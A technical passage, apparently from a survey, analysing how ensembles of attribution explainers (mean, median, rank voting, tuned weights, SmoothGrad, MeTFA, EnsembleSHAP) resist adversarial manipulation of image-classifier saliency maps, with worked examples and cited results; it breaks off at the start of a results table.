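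Rieger and Hansen's data include a case like member 3. They compared maps with the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On ResNet-101, the mean of all their gradient-based explainers and Grad-CAM scored 0.63, the same as SmoothGrad alone. The mean of just SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the two best single methods, scored 0.69. The pattern was the same on two other networks, although the gain on VGG19 was only from 0.64 to 0.65. They picked the pair after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison in its favor, and agreement with people doesn't prove that a map describes the network. Still, a defender who adds explainers to an ensemble just to make it larger may well be adding members like member 3.

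### What one manipulated member can do to the mean

Suppose an attacker turns member 3 into (0, 0, 1), a map that gives all the credit to the least important feature. The mean becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and feature 3 now ties for first place. The error of the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.14, seven times the error of either untouched member. The guarantee still holds because the average member error has risen to 0.433. The mean's advantage over the average member has also grown, from 0.053 to 0.293, because the manipulation increased the spread between members. A larger spread makes the identity look more favourable, even though the mean here has become less accurate.

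A different bound is more useful against an attacker. If m of the J members are manipulated and their maps change from Eⱼ to Eⱼ′, the mean changes by

Ē′ − Ē = (1/J) Σ (Eⱼ′ − Eⱼ)

where the sum runs over the manipulated members only. Two maps with no negative scores that each sum to one can differ by at most 2 in summed absolute difference, which happens when they have no feature in common. So the mean moves by at most 2m/J. For one member of three the limit is 0.67, and in the example the mean moved by 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4.

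This bound depends on the earlier steps. It fails for signed maps that are only scaled to sum to one, such as (5, −4). Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute scores, as *MESD* does, restores the bound.

The bound limits how much score the attacker can move, but people read a heat map by its brightest parts. Suppose two untouched members agree on which tenth of the pixels matters most, and the attacker makes the third spread its entire score evenly over a different tenth. Suppose also that scores are even within each of the other regions. The false region is then brighter than the real one in the combined map unless the untouched maps have more than about 55% of their total in their top tenth, so the attack works when those maps are diffuse.

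### The median

The feature-wise median takes the middle of the members' scores for each feature. Bhatt and colleagues describe the mean as the map with the smallest total squared distance to the members, and the median as the map with the smallest total absolute distance. Squaring gives distant members more influence on the mean.

In the example, the median before the attack is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1). After the attack it is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), so the features stay in the same order. Medians don't generally sum to one, so the defender has to rescale the result.

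If fewer than half of the members are manipulated, each feature's median score stays between the lowest and highest scores from the untouched members. In members 1 and 2, feature 1 scores between 0.5 and 0.7, feature 2 between 0.2 and 0.4, and feature 3 scores 0.1. These ranges don't overlap, so the attacker can't change the order of the features by manipulating member 3 alone. If the attacker also changes member 2 to (0, 0, 1), the median becomes (0, 0, 1) and the defence fails.

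Where the ranges overlap, a single manipulated member can decide the order. If the two untouched maps are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the attacker can make either feature come first by setting the third map to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The protection is therefore strongest for features on which the explainers agree.

The median also removes anything that only a minority of members highlight. For the maps (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it is zero everywhere. Speckled gradient maps rarely highlight the same pixels, so the median works better on pooled patches. It resists manipulation only while most members are unaffected, so the choice of explainers matters even more than it does for the mean. In an ensemble of three, an attack that exploits a weakness shared by two members affects a majority.

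### Dividing by disagreement

Rieger and Hansen's other rule, AGG-Var, lowers the score of features on which the members disagree. It divides the mean by the members' standard deviation at each feature, σᵢ, plus a constant ε that prevents division by very small numbers:

AGG-Varᵢ = Ēᵢ / (σᵢ + ε)

Rieger and Hansen tried setting ε to 1, 10 and 100 times the average σ and settled on 10. With that value, AGG-Var hardly differs from the plain mean. The divisor is 10 times the average σ where the members agree perfectly and 11 times where they disagree by the average amount, which lowers the score by only 9%. Even five times the average disagreement lowers it by only a third. That is probably why the two rules scored almost the same when Rieger and Hansen tested how well the maps picked out the regions that matter to a network. AGG-Var was ahead by 0.5 points on one of the five networks and by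 0.1 or nothing on the others, with scores between 77 and 87.

The rule has a much stronger effect when ε is small, as the three-feature example shows. The AGG-Var maps in the table are rescaled to sum to one, and ε stays fixed during the attack.

| Rule | Before the attack | After member 3 becomes (0, 0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) |
| Median | (0.50, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.10) |
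| AGG-Var, ε = 1.29 (ten times the average σ) | (0.49, 0.31, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.22, 0.37) |
| AGG-Var, ε = 0.01 | (0.39, 0.44, 0.18) | (0.39, 0.34, 0.27) |

With ε = 0.01, the rule keeps feature 3 in last place under attack. But it gets the order wrong when there is no attack, because the members agree more closely on feature 2 than on feature 1. Important features tend to have large scores, and large scores leave more room for disagreement. An attacker could exploit this by reducing one member's score for an important feature to zero, which lowers the mean and raises the divisor.

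Rieger and Hansen left AGG-Var out of their attacks, so their experiments don't show how well it resists manipulation. They omitted it because a loss with the attacker's variable in both the numerator and the denominator is awkward to optimise. The difficulty of testing AGG-Var is not evidence that it is harder to fool.

### Voting by rank

Rank voting discards the scores and keeps only each member's ordering of the features. The Borda count gives each feature its average rank,

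Bᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ rankⱼ(i)

where rank 1 is the member's most important feature and the lowest average wins. Reciprocal rank fusion rewards high places more strongly. It adds up

Rᵢ = Σⱼ 1 / (k + rankⱼ(i))

with k usually set to 60, and the highest total wins. Neither rule needs normalised maps.

In the three-feature example, the attack has no effect on either rule. Member 3 already ranked feature 3 first, with the other two tied, so changing its map to (0, 0, 1) doesn't change its ranking. The average ranks stay at 1.5, 2.17 and 2.33, in the right order.

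That result is misleading for images. A Borda count still averages ranks, so in a list of 50,176 pixels one member can move a pixel a very long way. Suppose two untouched members rank all the pixels identically and the attacker fully controls the third. The attacker puts the real top tenth in the last 5,018 places and the next tenth first. Every pixel in the real top tenth then has an average rank worse than 15,000, while every pixel in the next tenth averages better than 8,400. The top tenth of the ensemble map therefore contains none of the pixels that the untouched members put there. This hides the evidence, even though the attacker can promote only pixels that the untouched members rank fairly high.

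Reciprocal rank fusion does better in this case, since a last place from one member barely lowers a pixel's combined score. Its weakness is that a very high rank from one member raises the score a lot. With k = 60, the attacker can fill roughly a third of the top tenth with pixels that the other two members rank low. Taking the median of the ranks instead of the mean would stop both attacks, because the untouched members agree and are in the majority.

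The recent work on voting rules has studied the quality of explanations, not attacks. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combined three explainers for random forests on credit and health data: LIME, SHAP and Anchors. SHAP divides the prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added, and Anchors finds a rule that keeps the prediction fixed. For each input, they scored every explainer on simplicity, faithfulness and stability, converted the three scores into a weight, and compared ways of combining the weighted rankings.

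Adding up weighted values of 1/rank² worked better than the Condorcet method, which compares features in pairs and counts majority wins. With Condorcet, the combined ranking came last or almost last for simplicity on every dataset. The stated aim was only that the combined ranking should never be worst on any measure, but even with the 1/rank² sum it was worst for faithfulness on one credit dataset. SHAP alone was more stable than the combination on all five datasets, where stability meant resistance to noise in the data used to fit the explainer. Each comparison used only five or ten inputs, and few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant. A sum of 1/rank² would be a poor choice against an attacker. With equal weights, a feature that one manipulated method ranks first scores at least 1, while a feature that two other methods rank second gets only 0.5 from them.

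*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used a Borda count to combine LRP and Integrated Gradients, with neurons of language models as the features instead of pixels. The test deletes the lowest-ranked neurons and measures perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If the ranking is good, deleting them should do little harm. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity after deletion was 830 with LRP's ranking and 66 with the combined one. A control that randomly shuffled the Integrated Gradients ranks before averaging gave 119. The real combination beat the shuffled one, so agreement between the methods helped, but most of the improvement over LRP came from averaging its ranks with random ones. A stricter rule, which counts a neuron as unimportant only if both methods rank it near the bottom, did best, at 10.7.

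Taking each feature's minimum or maximum score is even simpler, but a rule that does well in noise tests can still be easy to attack. In Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues' test with mean-and-deviation scaling, the maximum had an instability of 0.207, well below the 0.325 for the mean. Yet the maximum is the easiest rule to beat for an attacker who wants to make a feature look important, because manipulating one member is enough, however many others there are.

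### Weights chosen for each input

Decker and colleagues replace the equal weights of the mean with weights that they compute anew for every input. The combined map is Σⱼ wⱼEⱼ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. To tune the weights for stability, their method works as follows:

1. Make 50 copies of the input with a little random noise added.
2. Run every member on every copy and record the change Dⱼ in each member's map.
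3. Compute the table M, where M_ij is the average over the copies of the product Dᵢ·Dⱼ. It is large when members i and j change a lot and in the same way.
4. Find the weights that minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ M_ij, which is the average squared change in the combined map.

The last step is a quadratic program, for which standard software quickly finds the best solution. To see why this helps, suppose that member 1's map has an average squared change of 1, member 2's has 4, and the two changes are unrelated. The plain mean of the two maps then has an average squared change of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than member 1 alone. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, better than either member.

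To tune for faithfulness, they measure infidelity instead of stability. They blur a random fifth of the image 50 times and look for the weights that make the scores in the blurred region best match the change in the model's output. Another version minimises both measures together.

Their first theorem generalises Rieger and Hansen's identity. It covers any measure of the form Q(E) = average of ‖γ₁E − γ₂‖², where γ₁ extracts something from the map, such as the total score in a region, and γ₂ is what it should equal, such as the fall in output when that region is blurred. For a combined map E_w,

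Q(E_w) = Σⱼ wⱼ Q(Eⱼ) − average of Σⱼ wⱼ‖γ₁(Eⱼ − E_w)‖²

If γ₁ leaves the map as it is, γ₂ is the correct map and the weights are equal, this is the earlier identity. Faithfulness doesn't require a correct map, because the model's own outputs take its place. By itself, this again guarantees only that the combined map does at least as well as the weighted average of its members. The optimisation guarantees that it does at least as well as the best member, because it can give that member a weight of 1.

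This stronger guarantee applies to the samples used to find the weights. A second theorem covers new samples, and limits the shortfall from the best possible weights to C√(4 ln(16k/δ)/m) with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of members and m the number of samples. For seven members, 50 samples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.79. But C is at least five times the largest value the measure can take, so the theorem allows a shortfall nearly four times the largest possible. At least 770 samples would be needed for the theorem to rule out any possible shortfall. The evidence that 50 are enough comes from the experiments, where Decker and colleagues tested the weights on 200 new samples per image.

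The stability test used 500 ImageNet images for each of five networks. The table gives the average change in the map under random noise, and lower is better. VarGrad, one of the seven combined methods, scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies between noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Best single member | Plain mean | AGG-Var | Weights tuned for stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
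| VGG16 | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.349 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.483 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.568 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.631 | 0.473 |

The plain mean loses to a single member on four of the five networks. The tuned weights win on all five. The faithfulness test used a different set of seven members and partly different networks. Its results are infidelity scores, for which lower is also better:

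| Network | Best single member | Plain mean | Weights tuned for faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Here the plain mean does worse in every comparison, though often by very little. No single explainer was best on all the networks in either table, which is a reason to combine several when a defender doesn't know which will do well.

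Tuning the weights for one quality can worsen the other. On MobileNetV2, weights tuned for faithfulness gave an average change of 0.792 under noise, compared with 0.586 for the plain mean and 0.536 for the combined version. Measures of faithfulness can also rank explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that no two of the three versions it compares always give the same order, so weights that are optimal for one may not be optimal for another. Decker and colleagues' weights did carry over to several related measures, such as one that greys out regions instead of blurring them.

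Adding members beyond the third helped little. On ResNet-18, the change under noise fell from 0.52 with two members to 0.43 with three, and then only to 0.41 with seven. The third member was Guided Backpropagation, the most stable one, so the first drop may be due more to the choice of explainer than to the number of members. Mixing types also helped a little. Three gradient-based members gave 0.65, three that alter the input gave 0.49, and all six gave 0.46.

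Tuning for stability takes much more computing than tuning for faithfulness because it requires 350 extra maps per image, one from each of the seven members for each of the 50 noisy copies. On a workstation graphics card, this took between 8 and 37 seconds per image, depending on the network. Tuning for faithfulness needs only the model's outputs for the blurred copies, and took 1.5 seconds or less.

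### Can an attacker steer the weights?

Decker and colleagues tested stability only against random noise of up to ±0.1 per pixel value, not against an attacker. Random noise is a mild test. In an image with 150,528 values, a random change has only about 1/388 of its length along any one direction, while an attacker can put the whole change into the worst direction. Guided Backpropagation may be an example of a method that is more stable than the plain gradient under noise but not under attack. On VGG16, its map changed about half as much under noise as the plain gradient's did. But when Rieger and Hansen attacked both methods on the same type of network, the correlation with the false target rose by 0.77 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.74 for the plain gradient. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on Guided Backpropagation also changed the images more.

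Computing the weights separately for each input means that an attacker can influence them, because the defender has only the image the attacker submitted. If one of three methods is manipulated, it supplies a third of the map when the weights are equal, but it can supply almost all of it when they are tuned. Decker and colleagues found that most methods' weights varied across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on the image.

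In the three-feature example, suppose the members' changes under noise are unrelated. The best weights are then inversely proportional to each member's average squared change. If all three change equally, each gets a third. Now suppose the attacker finds an image on which member 3 shows the false map (0, 0, 1) and has a tenth of the others' average squared change. Member 3's weight rises to 10/12, and the ensemble map becomes (0.10, 0.05, 0.85), which is far worse than the plain mean of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

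It is unknown whether an attacker can find such an image. An attack that ignores the weights would probably not produce one, because it fits the image precisely to one explainer and random noise is likely to disturb the result. The manipulated member would then lose weight, so the tuned weights would help the defender. An attacker who knows the method would add a term to the loss that rewards a steady false map. Computing the exact weights at each of 1,500 optimisation steps would take about 525,000 maps per image, but the attacker could make a rougher estimate from a handful of noisy copies instead of 50.

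Weights tuned for faithfulness are probably harder to manipulate. To get a high weight, a false map would have to predict how the model's output changes when parts of the image are blurred, and a small change to the image should leave most of those outputs about the same. But on ResNet-18, infidelity ranged only from 2.9 for the best member to 3.6 for the worst, so a false map might not lose much weight.

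A defender can limit the damage by fixing the weights in advance on trusted images. The attacker then can't influence the weights, but they also no longer adapt to each image. A compromise is to cap every weight, which adds only a simple linear constraint to the quadratic program. With seven members and a cap of 0.25, one manipulated member can supply at most a quarter of the map. A defender can also compute the weights for an image before and after a test attack to check whether the tuning helps the attacker, as it does if the attacked member's weight rises.

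## Averaging over altered inputs and baselines

A defender can also build an ensemble by running a single explainer many times, each time with a slightly altered copy of the input, a different baseline or a different subset of the features. The maps all measure the same thing on the same scale, so they need little preparation before averaging. However, any error built into the explainer appears in every run.

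### Noisy copies

SmoothGrad is the best-known ensemble of this kind, although Smilkov and colleagues didn't design it as a defence. If M(x) is the gradient map of an input x, the SmoothGrad map is

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

where each of the n copies has its own Gaussian noise εₖ with standard deviation σ.

As n grows, this average approaches the exact gradient of a different function. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

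E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x)

where f_σ(x) is the model's average output over noisy copies of x. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use this fact to extend a theory about smooth networks to ReLU networks, because f_σ has no creases even if f has millions.

In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), SmoothGrad's score for x₁ is the share of noisy copies in which x₁ is still the larger value, so the effect of the attacker's nudge depends on the noise level:

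| Noise σ | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

With σ = 0.1, an attacker has to lower x₁ by 0.18 to reduce its score to 0.1 while keeping the output at 1.00.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that raising σ brought back the original maps of manipulated images. They also tested attacks that target the smoothed map directly, as an attacker who knows about the smoothing could, and SmoothGrad was still substantially harder to manipulate than the plain gradient.

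### How much noise and how many copies

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They chose this range by eye on one network, and note that the best value depends on the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20% with about 50 copies, partly because of that advice.

Only a small part of the noise lies along any one direction, as with the random noise in Decker and colleagues' tests. For 10% noise on the usual 0–255 scale (σ = 25.5), that part is about 25.5. An attack that changes each value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 has a total length of 8 × 388, or 3,104. The attack is therefore much larger along its own direction, even though the noise typically changes individual values more.

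So theory guarantees very little protection here. The gradient of f_σ changes by at most roughly L/σ times the distance the input moves, where L is the maximum length of f's gradient. Two gradients no longer than L can't differ by more than 2L, so the bound gives no information once the attack is longer than two or three times σ. That corresponds to changing each value by about 0.16. The protection that Dombrowski and colleagues saw must come from how real networks behave, and a defender has to test for it.

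Averaging over too few copies can also rank the features wrongly. In the example above with σ = 0.1, 50 copies leave a standard error of 0.07 in x₁'s score, more than the difference between 0.53 and 0.47, so about three runs in ten would put the wrong feature first. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Fixing the noise in advance makes the map reproducible, but an attacker who learns the noise can optimise against it exactly. Drawing fresh noise for each run doesn't hide the average, because the attacker can estimate it with noise of their own.

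Averaging over copies also uses computation that a defender could use elsewhere. Myana and colleagues allowed Integrated Gradients 200 passes through the network, either as 200 steps for one image or as 20 steps for each of 10 noisy copies. They then disturbed each of 100 images with 50 random changes and recorded the largest change in the map. A relative version of this measure divides the map's change by the map's size, and the input's change by the input's size. Lower values are better on both measures.

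| Network | Absolute change, one image | Absolute change, ten copies | Relative change, one image | Relative change, ten copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 30.3 | 141.1 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 0.27 | 20.6 | 17.9 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 134.2 | 21.3 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 42.1 | 30.5 |

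By the absolute measure, averaging does better on all six networks. But it also shrinks the scores, because noise in the individual maps cancels out, and smaller scores have less room to change. By the relative measure, it does better on three networks, all transformers, and worse on the other three. Six networks are too few to conclude that averaging generally works better on transformers, and the tests used random changes rather than attacks.

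The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Myana and colleagues ran an insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and tracks how quickly the model's confidence rises. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on every network, scoring 0.18 on ResNet-101 compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. They didn't test the plain gradient, so the low score may come from using gradients at all rather than from averaging them. SmoothGrad did much better in Decker and colleagues' infidelity test.

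### Smoothing inside a single run

Dombrowski and colleagues' β-smoothing achieves much of this effect without an ensemble. It replaces every ReLU with a softplus when computing the map, without changing the network that makes the predictions. A β of about 1 worked well. For a network with one layer, they prove that this gives the same map as SmoothGrad with a noise distribution close to a Gaussian. The maps match because the slope of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging that step over the noise gives the S-shaped slope of a softplus.

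The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but the maps from β-smoothing and SmoothGrad looked similar there, and the two methods resisted direct attacks about equally well. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 of each. A defender who can edit the network's units seems to have little reason to choose SmoothGrad.

Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, stabilises Integrated Gradients. It follows the same path from the baseline to the input, but at each step it divides the change in the output among the features using the weights

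wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. A larger τ makes the weights more even, so a sudden jump in one gradient has less effect.

They attacked this method directly, with 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of three starting points. The attack changed no input value by more than 0.1 and kept the prediction fixed. Across six networks, the relative change ranged from 41 to 117 for Integrated Gradients and from 1 to 14 for ERIG. The attack also moved the Integrated Gradients maps about two to four times as far as random changes of the same maximum size had.

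This result is limited to an attack that tried to disrupt the map without aiming for a target map. It also doesn't cover SmoothGrad or any other average over copies of the input. As τ grows, ERIG approaches a uniform map, which is useless. It had not reached that point at τ = 3, the paper's setting, since its insertion score on ResNet-101 was 0.49, higher than that of Integrated Gradients.

### Averaging over baselines

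Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline as well as on the input. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. For a baseline (b₁, b₂), the integral works out to

IG₁ = (2 − b₁)(3 + b₂)/2 and IG₂ = (3 − b₂)(2 + b₁)/2

Three baselines that all give an output of 0 lead to three different maps:

| Baseline | Map |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 6) |
| (0, 3) | (6, 0) |
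| Average of the three maps | (3, 3) |

Every one of these maps sums to 6, so completeness doesn't help to choose between them. Whoever picks the baseline picks the answer.

The second map gives x₁ a score of zero because x₁ has the same value in the baseline as in the input. This happens with any model, since the formula multiplies each score by the difference between the input and the baseline. A lender who wants to hide a model's use of race could choose a baseline applicant of the same race as the real one. It can also happen by accident. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which can never be highlighted if the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and black is zero. Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline would fix that.

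Averaging over a fixed set of baselines means no one has to pick a single baseline, but the result still depends on which set is chosen. For example, a set containing only (0, 0) and (2, 0) gives (1.5, 4.5). An auditor, rather than the model's owner, should therefore choose the set before seeing any maps.

Expected gradients is the general form of this idea. Myana and colleagues describe it as averaging over baselines sampled from the data. Written out, the score is

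EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where x′ is a random example from the data and α is a random number between 0 and 1. With only one possible x′, this is ordinary Integrated Gradients. Each pass through the network can use a new x′ and a new α, so 200 passes can cover 200 baselines at the cost of one Integrated Gradients map with 200 steps, with some extra sampling error.

The scores then sum to the difference between this output and the average output, and they depend on the data. In the product example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent in the data and both average 1, the map is (2, 3). An applicant from a majority group gets a smaller score for group membership, because baselines from the same group contribute nothing to it. If seven in ten baselines share the applicant's group, the score is 30% of the average over the other three.

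Averaging over baselines can help against an input attack in the max(x₁, x₂) example if the baselines lie on both sides of the crease at x₁ = x₂. At the input (1.00, 0.99), the map is (0.50, 0.00) from the baseline (0.5, 0) and (0.02, 0.48) from the baseline (0, 0.5). Their average is (0.26, 0.24), and the attacker's nudge changes it only to (0.24, 0.26), whereas the map flipped completely with the single baseline (0, 0).

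The evidence from real networks is less encouraging. In the eXIAA tests, DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages over baselines, was only slightly more stable than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18 and far less stable on the transformer.

It is also hard to predict which baselines are harmless. Myana and colleagues tried twelve with ERIG on two networks, EVA-02 and ResNet-101. Plain colours mostly gave similar results to black in their tests of faithfulness and of overlap with the object in the image. Replacing black with Gaussian noise cut that overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 but hardly changed it on ResNet-101. Choosing a random colour for each image made ERIG about a hundred times less stable on ResNet-101, but not on EVA-02.

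### Averaging near the median

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, proposed a method called MeTFA that discards extreme scores before averaging. It works with any explainer:

1. Make N noisy copies of the input and run the explainer on each.
2. For each feature, sort its N scores.
3. Find the range that contains the true median score with 95% confidence. This uses only the fact that each score has an even chance of falling above or below the median, so it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.
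4. Average the scores inside that range.

With the default of 10 copies, MeTFA's definition keeps the second- to eighth-lowest scores for each feature, so the result is still close to a plain average. With 50 copies, it keeps only the middle 15. Under random noise, MeTFA's gradient maps varied 5% to 11% less than SmoothGrad's, a modest gain.

Gan and colleagues also tested MeTFA against attacks on CAM, LRP and MASK, using 100 ImageNet images. They used Zhang and colleagues' attack for CAM and MASK, and Dombrowski and colleagues' attack for LRP. The ordinary attacker aims at the undefended explainer. The adaptive attacker knows MeTFA's exact settings and adds a loss term that also pulls the MeTFA map towards the target.

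The table shows the average absolute difference per pixel between the target map and the map the defender sees. A larger difference is better for the defender. The last column gives the share of the defence's gain that survives the adaptive attack.

| Explainer | No defence | MeTFA, ordinary attack | MeTFA, adaptive attack | Gain that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAM | 0.0934 | 0.2785 | 0.1705 | 42% |
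| LRP | 0.0340 | 0.0657 | 0.0635 | 93% |
| MASK | 0.1453 | 0.1667 | 0.1648 | 91% |

When the attacker knows about the defence, MeTFA loses more than half of its protection for CAM but keeps nearly all of it for LRP. It keeps 91% for MASK, but this is less impressive because MeTFA added so little distance there to begin with.

Gan and colleagues conclude that MeTFA weakens even an attacker who knows about it. Their results support this for the attacker they tested, but a stronger one is easy to imagine. Their adaptive loss still includes the term for the undefended map, which the defender never looks at, so the attack is partly optimized for the wrong goal. The comparison also lacks a control for smoothing without an attack. For CAM and MASK, the target is the normal map of the original photograph, and smoothing would move a map some distance from that target even without an attack. Some of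 the 0.2785 may therefore reflect smoothing rather than resistance to manipulation.

The experiments didn't include attacks on LIME or other explainers that work by sampling, because the existing attacks needed gradients of the attribution map with respect to the image. The results therefore don't show whether those explainers resist manipulation.

MeTFA had a small effect on faithfulness, lowering it for two methods and raising it for a third. Gan and colleagues combined the insertion test with its opposite, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels first. On 1,000 images, the combined score fell from 0.466 to 0.433 for a variant of CAM and from 0.401 to 0.374 for RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. It rose from 0.236 to 0.277 for a method similar to MASK. When they repeated the test on noisy versions of the images, all three methods scored better with MeTFA, but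 such a test naturally favours maps averaged over noise.

### Votes over random subsets

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) explains a classifier that is already an ensemble. The classifier selects a small random subset of the input, labels it with a base model, repeats this perhaps a thousand times with different subsets, and outputs the label with the most votes. Developers use such classifiers because an attacker who alters a few words or image patches can influence only the votes from subsets that contain them.

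If the input has d features, the score of feature i is

αᵢ = (1/d) × (share of votes for the winning label among subsets that contain i)

Suppose a text has four words and each vote uses two of them. The base model outputs "spam" whenever its input includes word 1 or word 2, so five of the six possible pairs produce a "spam" vote. Words 1 and 2 each score 0.25, because every pair containing them produces a "spam" vote, while words 3 and 4 each score 0.17. The scores sum to 5/6, the overall share of "spam" votes. Words 3 and 4 get credit only for appearing alongside word 1 or 2, so the order of the scores means more than their size. Wang and Jia prove that this order matches the order of the Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

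The classifier already computes the votes to make its prediction, so producing the map adds only about 0.03 seconds. In one test on film reviews altered by an attacker, deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP scored highest changed the label in 98% of cases, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME. The comparison gives EnsembleSHAP an advantage, because Wang and Jia ran the other two methods on the base model to save computation but scored them on the voting ensemble.

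EnsembleSHAP also guarantees that if an attacker changes the predicted label by altering at most T features, at least a certain number of the altered features will be among the top-scoring ones. To change the label, the attacker must switch enough votes, and only votes from subsets containing an altered feature can switch. Those votes raise the altered features' scores for the new label. Unaltered features gain much less, because they rarely share a small subset with an altered one.

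For images, Wang and Jia treated square patches as features, showed the base model 5% of them at a time and reported the top 5%. If the attacker alters one patch, the guaranteed detection rate averages 96% on ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet), 90% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet-100. With five altered patches, it falls to 84%, 64% and 63%. The voting classifiers got 94%, 72% and 70% of clean images right, so the guarantee comes with a fairly inaccurate classifier on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

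The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that leaves the label unchanged, such as Dombrowski and colleagues', because the proof applies only when votes have to switch. The counting in the proof still limits such an attack a little. With 256 patches and 13 per vote, altering five patches can change an unaltered patch's share of votes by at most 22 percentage points, but the altered patches' own scores can change by any amount. An attack that changes every pixel slightly also falls outside the guarantee, because it alters every feature. Neither the guarantee nor the limit on vote shares applies to an ordinary network that processes the whole input once.

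### Cost and shared errors

An ensemble over altered inputs or baselines can take much more computation than an ensemble over different explainers. SmoothGrad takes about 50 passes through the model. MeTFA takes about 10,000 when it applies LIME to 10 copies of the input, since each LIME map needs about 1,000. Computing one map each with LRP and Grad-CAM takes about two passes in total, and adding a single LIME map brings the total to about 1,000.

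The more serious difference is in which errors averaging removes. Averaging removes only the spread between members, according to the identity that justifies it. Noisy copies of one explainer differ mainly by noise, so averaging them removes the noise and leaves any error they share. Gan and colleagues admit that their method can do little for an explainer with major problems, such as one that gives every feature the same score.

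The product example shows such a shared error. If a developer adds 1 to both inputs and changes the model to subtract 1 from each, the outputs stay the same. But a baseline of (0, 0) now corresponds to (−1, −1) in the old units, and the Integrated Gradients map changes from (3, 3) to (3, 2). Averaging over noisy copies still gives (3, 2), no matter how many copies the defender uses.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports the same behaviour in image networks. SmoothGrad always responded to such a shift in the same way as the method it smoothed. Even with smoothing, the shift changed maps from LRP and from methods with an all-zero reference point, but not maps that used a black image as the reference, because the black image shifts along with the input.

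Different kinds of explainers are less likely to share such an error, but their average is harder to interpret. A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed model, while the average of an LRP map and a Grad-CAM map isn't the gradient of any particular model. A defender can also combine both kinds of averaging. Running both LRP and Grad-CAM on ten noisy copies of an input takes about 20 passes, far less computation than a single LIME map.

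## Testing the ensemble against an attacker who knows it

Rieger and Hansen ran the main experiment on whether an ensemble of different explainers can resist an attacker who knows how it works. They averaged the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LRP maps of a VGG16 network. The attacker knew the network's weights, which methods were in the ensemble and how much each counted in the average, and could change the image's pixels but not the network.

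### The attack on the mean

For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, Rieger and Hansen tried to make the ensemble map look like that of a different photograph. They used Dombrowski and colleagues' gradient descent method, but with the ensemble map in the loss instead of a single explainer's map. For comparison, they also attacked each member of the ensemble separately, as well as Integrated Gradients, which was not in the ensemble.

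The middle two columns of the table show how much closer each attack brought the map to its target, so lower numbers are better for the defender. The last column shows how much the attack changed the image.

| Map under attack | Rise in correlation with target | Rise in top-10% overlap with target | Mean squared change to the image |
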